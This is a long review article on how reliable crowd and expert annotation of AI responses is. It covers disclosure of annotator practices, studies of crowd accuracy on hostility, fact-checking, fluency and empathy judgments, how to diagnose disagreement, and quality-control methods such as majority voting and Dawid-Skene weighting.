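The companies with the most widely used models now publish much less about their data than NVIDIA does about its open data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to Claude 4 and GPT-5. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including who the annotators were, how the company chose and trained them, how many preference labels it collected, and whether it released the labels. Most of the answers came from a few early papers, mainly those on InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2.

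Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI hired or prepared annotators after the InstructGPT paper. Anthropic says in its Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents that it engages and manages data workers through outside platforms, and it lists the kinds of task they do. Google mentions considering diversity in some of its data collection, but Chalkidis found no details of how it screened or trained annotators. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, far more than Anthropic's roughly 160,000, but not how many people made them. It described tests of reading, writing and knowledge of its guidelines, but these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Alibaba says that annotators ranked responses for Qwen but gives no information about who they were.

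The audit had no question specifically about agreement rates, and it ends in 2025, so later documents may contain more information. Even if a company published a rate, outsiders would need most of the missing details to interpret it. A 75% agreement rate could come from screened experts comparing two excellent answers, or from casual workers comparing a good answer with a terrible one.

Outsiders can measure agreement from a developer's released data if it includes every annotator's answer. Anthropic's early dataset, the only preference data that the audit found from these six model families, records one choice per comparison, so anyone who wants an agreement rate has to pay for new labels, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did. NVIDIA first published only average scores for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of its current dataset, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update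 includes the individual annotations.

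## Which judgments of text crowds get right and which they get wrong

When a worker picks the better of two replies, the choice may reflect tone, truth, completeness and length together, so an overall agreement rate can't show which of these the worker judged well. Studies that ask a narrower question and compare the answers with an expert's verdict or a published fact-check are more informative. Many of these studies come from outside AI feedback projects, so they are better evidence of which kinds of judgment workers tend to get wrong than of the error rate in any particular dataset.

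### Hostility in short comments

Crowds can do well when a text is short and contains everything needed to judge it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The comments came from the accounts of six political parties and had a median length of 14 words. A comment counted as hostile only if workers said both that it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and that it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific and kept six after a qualification test. For 1,200 comments, a majority vote of three or six workers decided the label.

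An expert then labelled 120 of these comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (95% confidence interval about 81% to 93%; kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous.

Agreement between the expert and a single worker averaged a kappa of 0.65, while agreement between two workers averaged only 0.47. Although the figures come from different numbers of comments, they suggest that the workers shared the expert's idea of hostility but made more random errors, which voting can reduce.

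Individual workers were much less dependable on some topics. Two workers agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics, but on only 56% to 69% when the topic was contested. Workers also agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than about whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). Judging hostility is harder because a comment can attack immigration policy without attacking immigrants. On a topic where two workers agree only 56% of the time, many majority labels would probably change if different workers voted, even though the dataset as a whole looks sound.

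### True and false statements

Judging whether a statement is true usually requires information from outside the text. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) tested whether crowds could do this by asking US workers to rate statements by American and Australian politicians. Professional fact-checkers had already published verdicts on all the statements. Ten workers rated each statement. They had a search engine and had to cite a web page for every rating.

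The workers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, with alphas between 0.07 and 0.13. Their average ratings were more useful, but not for fine gradations. The American fact-checker PolitiFact uses six levels of truth, and statements it rated "False" received much the same average ratings from workers as those in its lowest category, "Pants on Fire". When Soprano merged the six levels into two, the averages for the truer and falser halves differed clearly. Workers did worse on half-truths. Even when the averages differ clearly, the two groups' ratings can overlap, so some statements may still get the wrong verdict.

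A second experiment, in 2020, used 60 statements about COVID-19, ten from each PolitiFact level. The search engine left out PolitiFact's site so that workers couldn't copy the answer. Workers picked the exact level 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their political views, while guessing would have given 17%. Yet the average of ten ratings again separated true statements from false ones once the levels were merged, because enough of the individual errors cancelled out.

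Soprano also examined 24 of the most often misjudged statements by hand, and some had more than one problem:

- Four were hard in themselves, for example because they turned on medical terms or required legal knowledge.
- For another four, workers found no relevant evidence and guessed.
- For four more, they found evidence that covered only part of the statement.
- Four were blatant falsehoods that workers rated as true, probably because the politician really had said them.
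- Thirteen sounded more or less plausible than they were. In most of these cases, workers had found a fact-check with the correct verdict but changed the rating to fit their own opinion.

One of the 24 was a true claim that nobody had suggested cancelling Mardi Gras in 2020. Some workers doubted it, and some looked up Mardi Gras 2021 by mistake.

Workers' effort mattered as much as difficulty. Soprano repeated the COVID-19 task with new workers every month from May to August. In May, about 15% of the answers on these 24 statements cited an irrelevant page and gave an explanation that didn't support the rating. By August, 75% did, and the average time workers spent on a statement had fallen from 222 to 140 seconds. The statements, instructions and pay had not changed, so a good result from one group of workers does not guarantee a good result from the next.

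### Factual errors in fluent answers

Workers who compare two AI responses often don't have to cite a source, and they consider other things besides truth. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how well people notice factual errors under these conditions. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, with planned flaws such as factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers then edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the plan.

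On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Twenty experts judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which started at 1000. The table gives the ratings for seven of the 12 kinds of answer.

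| Kind of answer | Workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Long, correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major factual errors | 937 | 832 |

Workers rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short, correct ones (970), while experts rated the short, correct answers (1029) above the long ones with errors (892). If a tie counts as half a win, these ratings imply that workers would favour the long answer with errors about 58% of the time, and that experts would favour the short, correct one about 69% of the time.

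Some of the major errors were obvious, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from workers more than adding several major errors did. The ratings imply that when both answers are correct, workers would favour the longer one 67% of the time and experts 68%. When both answers are long, experts would favour a correct one over one with several major errors 83% of the time, but workers only 59%.

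Careless clicking can't fully explain this result, because it would push all the ratings towards 1000 but would not put false answers above correct ones. A shared preference for longer answers would do that, and voting would not remove it. The workers also seem to have missed many of the errors. When Wu and Aji asked workers to judge accuracy alone, they rated short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct answers (955 and 963).

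The experts also missed or forgave errors, rating long answers with one minor error (1137) above short correct ones (1029). The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, which a reader is unlikely to catch without looking them up.

Agreement between the workers and the experts was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08. The kappa treats a tie as a third answer, so it also counts disagreements over whether either answer was better. The experts' ratings are imprecise too, because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. The experiment shows that ordinary workers' judgments can differ greatly from experts' when the workers compare fluent answers without having to check them, but its figures may not apply to the screened contractors who do much of this work in 2026.

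### Applying a written definition

A codebook should make labelling easier because it tells workers what each label means. Nakamura and colleagues had three PhD students label texts with codebooks for 14 political science tasks, and gave the same codebooks to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. Each worker labelled 20 texts for one task. The researchers recruited native English speakers with good records on the platform CloudResearch Connect, disabled copying and pasting, and screened out people who failed attention checks.

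The workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The table shows the average alpha with a student for all 14 tasks, for the easier and harder halves, and for four individual tasks. The easier half is the seven tasks on which the students agreed most with one another.

| Task | Models and students | Workers and students |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 tasks | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Seven easier tasks | 0.36 | 0.21 |
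| Seven harder tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Taxes | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Smoking-ban enforcement | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Climate change as a security issue | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Western dysfunction in Chinese state media | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The models agreed with the students more closely than the workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. The average gap in alpha was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.23, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The workers agreed more closely on two tasks, including the one on Chinese state media. On the remaining task, about gun control, both the models and the workers agreed with the students less than chance would predict.

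The alphas would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of texts. For each task, the researchers chose the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, so contested texts made up half the sample. With 20 texts per task, the alpha for any single task is also very uncertain. The students, who were the paper's authors, had no training in the tasks, did not discuss hard cases, and had rebuilt the codebooks from published articles. The figures are also for single workers, and a majority vote, like the one in the TikTok project, might have matched the students better.

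In a smaller comparison, Nakamura and colleagues had five political scientists with relevant expertise label the same texts for the climate security and fiscal policy tasks. On the clear texts, two specialists agreed 93% of the time, a student and a specialist 90%, and a worker and a specialist only 68%. On the contested texts, specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time. Workers agreed with specialists 66% of the time and students did so 56% of the time, but the sample is too small to rank workers and students.

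On these two tasks, the workers fell short on texts that specialists found easy. Some workers may have skimmed the text or the codebook, or misunderstood the definition. Across all 14 tasks, workers disagreed with one another more often on contested texts (roughly two-fifths of them) than on clear ones (roughly a quarter), so they were not simply answering at random. A clearer codebook also reduced their disagreement on the one task where the researchers tried it.

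### Distinctions that depend on meaning

Some labels depend on working out who or what a writer is referring to. The task in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. The reference labels for the 174 comments were Hartmann's own, but a colleague's labels matched them well, with a kappa of 0.83, and Hartmann had left out truly ambiguous comments.

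Crowd workers on Prolific who had declared skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for workers who had not. Hartmann suspects Prolific's category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Seven local students, chosen for their good results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104), and two of the students had taken a related course.

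A majority vote of the students and the self-declared experts was right on 86.2% of comments. About 12 of them labelled a typical comment. If each had been right 70% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 90% of the time. Many people must therefore have made the same mistake on some comments. One known cause is that many participants labelled "everyone" and "no one" as generic, although the instructions classed them as plural. But this affected only three comments, so it explains little of the shortfall.

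Judgments about feelings can be even harder. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared crowd workers with three communication experts on 21 questions about conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Agreement, measured by median weighted kappa, was 0.58 between experts but only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating.

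The crowd agreed most closely with the experts on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa was only 0.12 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Warmth often appears in the wording, while a dismissive reply can sound friendly. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", and the experts thought this brushed aside the other person's own experience. One worker agreed, but three others marked it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

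In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts disagreed in this way. Workers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. If they were equally generous to every reply, the generosity would cancel out when they compared two replies, but mistaking dismissal for support would not. Averaging several workers' ratings did not close the gap with the experts.

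The experts' view is not always the right standard, however. In one set of conversations, the people seeking support had rated the replies themselves. The workers' ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers caution that this may be because the workers and the support seekers both rated generously. Still, crowd ratings may be more useful for learning whether users will feel understood than for learning whether a reply follows good practice.

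Experts also find some distinctions hard. The two experts in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* often disagreed about what had happened to a disputed claim, but they almost always agreed on whether the model had explicitly apologised (kappa 0.91). An apology is visible in the text, whereas a model can back away from a claim gradually.

Crowd workers can also be unreliable when they judge how an AI assistant treats its user. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed how well 900 responses supported the user's agency, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was low (alpha = 0.32). When the researchers read cases on which the workers and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI judge. They suspected that the workers lacked subject knowledge or had spent too little time. However, the researchers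 had set up the AI judge themselves, so they were not neutral.

### What predicts trouble

The need to check facts is one of the clearest signs that crowd labels may be wrong. Soprano's workers had to search for evidence, and their average ratings could separate true from false. Wu and Aji's workers did not have to look anything up, and major errors barely lowered their ratings. The two projects also differed in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole difference. But if workers have neither a reason nor the time to check a claim, their preference for a response containing it is poor evidence that the claim is true.

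Workers can see an answer's length and fluency without research, so they may rate a polished answer highly despite errors they haven't checked for. Wu and Aji's workers gave nearly the same rating to fluent answers with several major factual errors (1025) as to correct answers with grammatical mistakes (1015). The experts rated the correct answers more than 200 points higher.

Workers also tend to make more mistakes on fine distinctions, especially when the label depends on what a writer meant or how a reader would feel. They were better at recognising that a comment mentioned immigrants than at deciding whether it was hostile, and better at recognising warmth than dismissal. Adding levels to a scale can create the same difficulty, as the confusion between PolitiFact's two lowest categories shows.

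Special knowledge matters for medical and legal claims, but general background is a poor guide to who has it. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, workers with a degree, more political knowledge or a habit of following the news agreed with the students about 5 or 6 percentage points more often, but none of these differences was reliable once the researchers compared workers on the same task. Soprano found no significant link between education and the ability to tell true statements from false ones, and only a weak correlation (0.15) between that ability and scores on a short reasoning test. These results suggest that a developer should test people on the task itself instead of relying on a degree or an online profile, though specialists may still do better than other people.

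The evidence that longer texts are harder to judge is weaker. Experts often disagreed about long AI-written research reports, but those reports were also complex. Nakamura and colleagues found that agreement between workers and students fell by only about 1 percentage point for every extra 100 words, and the effect was not statistically reliable. Length may matter mainly because a longer response contains more claims to check and more places where an error can go unnoticed.

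Unanimous votes are most reassuring when the text contains the evidence workers need to judge it, as the TikTok comments often did. When workers share a preference for longer answers, they may agree only because one answer was longer. They may also all choose an answer without noticing that it is flattering or deceptive.

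## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about a politician, and two workers have to say whether it is offensive. One says yes and the other says no. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Carelessness.** One of them skimmed the joke or clicked the wrong button.
- **An unclear rule.** "Offensive" could mean offensive to the politician, to most readers, or to the worker.
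- **No settled opinion.** One of them would answer differently tomorrow, or if the question used other words.
- **Different values.** One thinks politicians are fair game, and the other thinks an AI model shouldn't mock anybody.

When workers disagree because one was careless or a rule was unclear, the developer can discard the careless label or rewrite the rule. But if they disagree because their values differ, using the majority's label trains the model on the majority's values, perhaps without anyone having decided to do that. One label from each worker isn't enough to tell these causes apart, so the developer has to collect more labels, some of them from the same people.

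### A test for each explanation

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show workers some items twice, including obvious ones | Answers change even on obvious items |
| Unclear rule | Rewrite the rule and have people relabel the same items | Workers disagree less |
| No settled opinion | Repeat hard items later and in different words | Answers change on hard items but not on obvious ones |
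| Different values | Compare each worker's answers across repeated and related items | Each worker is consistent, but they still disagree under a clear rule |

A repeated comparison should swap the positions of the two responses. Otherwise a worker who always clicks the left-hand one will look perfectly consistent.

Consistent workers can still be wrong, so a developer should check any disputed facts before concluding that workers have different values. Workers can also misread a rule the same way every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who question in *Position* whether preference labels reflect real preferences, warn that repeating a question can't detect this. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend pilot tests and asking workers to explain their labels, which can show whether two people understood the question the same way.

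Repeats also help to interpret agreement between workers. Suppose workers give the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time. This would happen if each had a steady view but randomly reported the opposite 10% of the time. Two workers with identical views would then also agree 82% of the time. If two workers agree only 66% of the time, their steady views must differ on about a quarter of the comparisons.

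Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each worker's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per worker, which is enough to spot someone clicking at random but not to rank the other workers. If a worker gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of consistent answers is 58% to 92%.

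### How often people change their answers

People can be inconsistent even about their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), workers on Prolific saw two responses to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored information about them and one that did not, and chose the one they would rather receive. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 57% to 77%).

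People who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The sample is small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their reward model.

That 68% is close to the 63% to 77% agreement between different people in OpenAI's and Anthropic's two-way comparisons. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that two people with the same values can disagree on about a third of comparisons.

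*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Yet alpha between annotators was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators apparently applied consistent but different standards for when two texts mean the same thing, although a one-point margin on a five-point scale allows for some inconsistency.

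### Inconsistent scores in two feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individual people scored similar items consistently in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

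These figures don't measure how often people contradicted themselves, because similar items can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply. In a broader count of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%, and it was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. That count probably includes many pairs with the same prompt but different replies.

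The 673 PluriHarms observations came from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged one request more harmful in four of the pairs and considered the two requests equivalent in the other three, which makes those three a better test. In the equivalent pairs, 29% of workers' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two requests, and 17% differed by more than 30. In the unequal pairs, 8% of workers' scores were more than 15 points higher for the milder request.

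To find out why people were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. In one of the 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

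These explanations are educated guesses, because the researchers had only the texts and scores. All 25 cases of "no opinion" involved greetings, thanks or factual questions. Somebody who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 may have no opinion about greetings, or may have entered the scores without looking. The researchers also did not require the earlier conversations to match, so the same "thank you" exchange could have followed good advice once and bad advice another time. Because they classified only inconsistent cases, the results can't show how often workers in general lack an opinion.

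### Whether inconsistency averages out

Random changes of answer should largely cancel out in the average. That seems to have happened with one PluriHarms pair, two wordings of a request for help finding security flaws in an app. About 22% of workers scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49.

A similar share of workers, 24%, were this inconsistent about two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One worker scored them 100 and 0. Here the average scores also differed, at 80 for the request that mentioned ignoring alarms and 65 for the one that mentioned maximising power output. If the requests are equivalent, the wording changed the average by 15 points, and hiring more workers would not remove that difference. But a single researcher decided that they were equivalent, and a worker might reasonably find the request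 to ignore alarms more worrying.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether less consistent workers judged harm differently. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the spread of each worker's scores within a theme by the spread in random sets of that worker's scores. They considered workers with lower ratios more consistent. The half of workers with the lower ratios scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

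They then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five workers and taking their majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. According to the main text, leaving out the less consistent half of the workers flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix reports 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

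This result shows that the choice of workers affects the verdict, but not that filtering makes the verdict more accurate. The ratio does not measure whether people give the same answer when asked again. A worker who scores every privacy request 80 gets a low ratio, while one who sensibly scores a question about a chief executive's degree 5 and a request for pupils' personal details 80 gets a higher one. Removing workers with high ratios could therefore remove careful judges, or people with a more lenient view of harm.

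Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency won't average out over a large dataset if wording affects many people in the same way, or if inconsistent workers are also more lenient. This challenges the usual defence of current practice, which relies on such averaging. The reactor scores support the point about wording, but they cover only one pair of requests. The point about leniency depends on the questionable ratio.

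They also consider whether a more elaborate statistical model could account for the inconsistency by estimating each worker's reliability. They answer that such a model would treat workers who have no opinion and workers whose opinion depends on the wording as the same kind of noise, although a developer should discard the label when there is no opinion and improve the question when the wording changes the answer.

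The paper argues that the inconsistencies aren't simply due to inattention, because they persist among workers who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. This argument is good for hard questions but less convincing for greetings. The study did not include training a reward model, so it doesn't show whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would improve one.

### Rewriting an unclear rule

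Sometimes a better codebook removes much of the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues compared students, crowd workers and language models on 14 labelling tasks. The three students had agreed poorly on one task, which was to identify texts about an adversary's domestic politics. For that task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the students relabelled the same texts, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

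The students had revised the rules themselves, so they may have agreed more partly because they knew what the new wording was meant to settle. Nakamura and colleagues also tested crowd workers, who didn't have this advantage. They randomly gave 10 workers the old rules and 12 others the new ones, with the same 20 texts. Alpha was 0.05 with the old rules and 0.36 with the new ones, and the fall in disagreement was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the rules.

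It is less clear that the workers became more accurate. They agreed with the students 60% of the time under the old rules and 66% under the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Workers can also agree because a rule leads them to ignore what matters. If the codebook told them to answer yes whenever a text contained the word "election", they would agree with each other almost perfectly but miss a text about a coup that didn't use the word.

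One check suggests that the new codebook avoided this problem. Students using it disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so the clearer wording had not led them to share an interpretation that differed from the original. However, the codebook test covers only one task, and some texts were still contested under the new rules.

### When experts disagree

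Asking experts does not always settle a dispute. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30. This statistic is close to 1 when ratings depend mainly on the response, and close to 0 when they depend mainly on the rater or on chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least about ADHD.

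Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the disagreement was not random. In interviews, they described different approaches to treatment. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and a third paid more attention to culture. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 for keeping a suicidal person talking and another gives it 1 for not directing them to emergency help, the average of 3 represents neither view. A model trained on such averages may learn an approach that no psychiatrist would recommend.

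Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are in the profession, and people may find principled reasons for a rating after they have given it. Clinicians in other studies have agreed much more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a rubric with categories ranging from best practice to high potential for harm, and their inter-rater reliability was about 0.77. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), one clinician's judgment of safety matched the majority of the others 80% of the time, leaving out ties, and clinicians agreed more about safety than about which response was better overall. These studies show that experts can agree about safety in mental health, but they can't show why the psychiatrists agreed so much less, because the responses, rubrics and statistics differed between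 studies.

Individual experts change their minds too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and all the others moved by one point. The published percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, a developer who uses one expert's verdicts as reference labels should have that expert judge some of the items again.

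### Deciding what counts as an error

After these tests, a developer still has to decide whose judgment the labels should reflect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for workers, and what counts as a wrong label depends on the role.

In what Coyne calls the extension model, workers apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. If the developer thinks the joke about the politician is acceptable, a worker who sincerely marks it offensive has still made an error. Agreement with the developer's own labels is a good measure of accuracy here, so it makes sense to drop workers who often disagree.

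In the evidence model, workers help the developer find something out. If the question is whether the joke misquotes the politician, there is a right answer, and agreement between workers is some evidence that they have found it. But if the question is how the public would react, a split vote may be the correct result. If 30% of the public would take offence, about 30% of a representative group of workers should say they are offended. High agreement would then suggest that the group is unrepresentative, and a majority vote would discard the percentage the developer wanted to know.

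In the authority model, workers represent the public and decide what the chatbot may say. A worker's considered vote isn't wrong just because the developer or an expert disagrees, so Coyne advises against using either agreement or the developer's labels to validate it. The selection of workers matters much more, because their authority depends on being representative. A developer undermines that authority by removing people who vote differently from its staff. Repeats are still useful for catching careless clicks, which don't express anyone's decision.

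Coyne places OpenAI's early summary work and InstructGPT in the extension model, because OpenAI wanted workers to apply its researchers' standards. Anthropic's chat project fits the evidence model better, because Anthropic mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Instructions often leave the worker's role unclear. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that workers can't tell from such wording whether to follow company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement in many projects, but does not test the idea.

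Coyne mainly recommends splitting a broad judgment into separate questions and choosing the workers' role for each. For the joke, a developer could ask trained workers whether it breaks company policy, people with access to sources whether it misquotes the politician, and a representative group whether they find it offensive. A worker who finds the joke offensive when nine others don't has not necessarily made a mistake.

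## Making crowd labels more accurate

Once a developer has decided whose judgment the labels should reflect, they need to get workers to apply it. Clear rules and training prevent many errors, and combining several workers' votes removes some of the rest.

### The procedure from start to finish

OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries is still one of the best-documented examples of quality control. Workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues describe how they trained and supervised them. A developer can follow much the same steps:

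1. Researchers label a sample themselves and settle their disputes. At OpenAI, they did many comparisons, hired a few workers to do the same task, and talked through the disagreements.
2. They write the codebook, using the disputes to decide which rules and examples it needs. A trial with a few workers then shows what is still unclear. OpenAI ran one before a larger group began scoring summaries from 1 to 7.
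3. Workers train and take a test. OpenAI paid them to label a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons told them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
4. The developer mixes items with known answers into the ordinary work. The answers should come from researchers or checkable facts, not from what most workers chose. OpenAI's researchers instead labelled some comparisons from time to time and measured how often each worker agreed with them.
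5. Everyone labels some of the same items. At OpenAI, about 10% to 20% of each worker's comparisons came from a shared pool.
6. Workers and researchers discuss disagreements, but only after recording their own answers. OpenAI used a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls.
7. The developer watches for drift, a gradual change in how workers judge. Most of OpenAI's batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people. If workers had started to prefer one kind more often, their standards would probably have changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

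Questions with known answers are better for catching bad workers than for ranking good ones. If a worker gets 40 out of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. The drift check can't reveal a mistake that workers have made from the beginning.

OpenAI also had workers write down what they thought each summary meant before they read the original post. This exposed ambiguous sentences that workers might have missed if they had already known the story. OpenAI didn't test these steps separately, so its results don't show how much each one helped.

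### Why dropping weak labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve their data by removing the weaker labels. Workers had recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. For each worker, the researchers worked out a confidence level above which they expected the worker's labels to match their own 80% of the time. Reward models trained without the less confident labels were less accurate, so those labels were still useful, though less so than the confident ones. Leaving out workers who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help either.

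This makes sense if most of the weak labels were still right. Even the least skilled workers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and OpenAI had already dismissed its lowest performers. Removing the worst workers could have a different effect on an open platform, where some people click at random.

Wrong labels in a test set can make a worse model look better, so Stiennon and colleagues used only the higher-confidence labels when choosing between finished reward models.

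### Taking a majority vote

Suppose three workers vote on each comparison, and each is independently right 83% of the time, as OpenAI's 72% agreement would imply. All three are right on 57% of comparisons (0.83³) and exactly two on 35% (3 × 0.83² × 0.17), so the majority is right about 92% of the time.

A majority vote raises agreement with a researcher less than it raises accuracy, because the researcher makes mistakes too. If the researcher is also right 83% of the time, a majority that is right 92% of the time should agree with them on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, up from 72% for one worker.

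That rise doesn't show how often workers and researchers make the same errors. If everyone, including the researchers, got the same one comparison in ten wrong, and each person were right on about 81% of the rest, the majority vote of three workers would also agree with a researcher about 77% of the time, but it would be right on only 81% of all comparisons, not 92%.

Voting also costs more. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Extra votes are easiest to justify when each label matters a lot, as in a small test set.

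### Giving more weight to better workers

A majority vote counts every worker's vote equally, even if one worker is much more accurate than the others. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each worker's accuracy without knowing the correct answers and weights the votes accordingly.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge the same 20 pairs of responses. They all agree on 10 pairs. Ben is outvoted on 4, Cal on 4 and Ana on 2. If the two responses appear in random order, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a single accuracy figure per worker is enough. The calculation goes as follows:

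1. Assume for now that the majority is always right.
2. Compare each worker with the majority. Ana matches it on 18 of the 20 pairs, for an estimated accuracy of 90%. Ben and Cal each match it on 16, for 80%.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the chance that the majority is right on each pair. At 90% accuracy, Ana is right nine times as often as she is wrong, so her vote has a weight of 9. Ben's and Cal's votes each have a weight of 4. When several workers choose the same response, their weights multiply. On the pairs where Ana is outvoted, Ben and Cal's choice has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16 against her 9, so the chance that the majority is right is 16 / (16 + 9) = 64%.
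4. Recalculate each worker's accuracy, using these chances as partial credit. On each pair where Ana was outvoted, she now gets 0.36 of a right answer, and Ben and Cal get 0.64. Over all 20 pairs, Ana's accuracy comes to 89%, and Ben's and Cal's to 76%.
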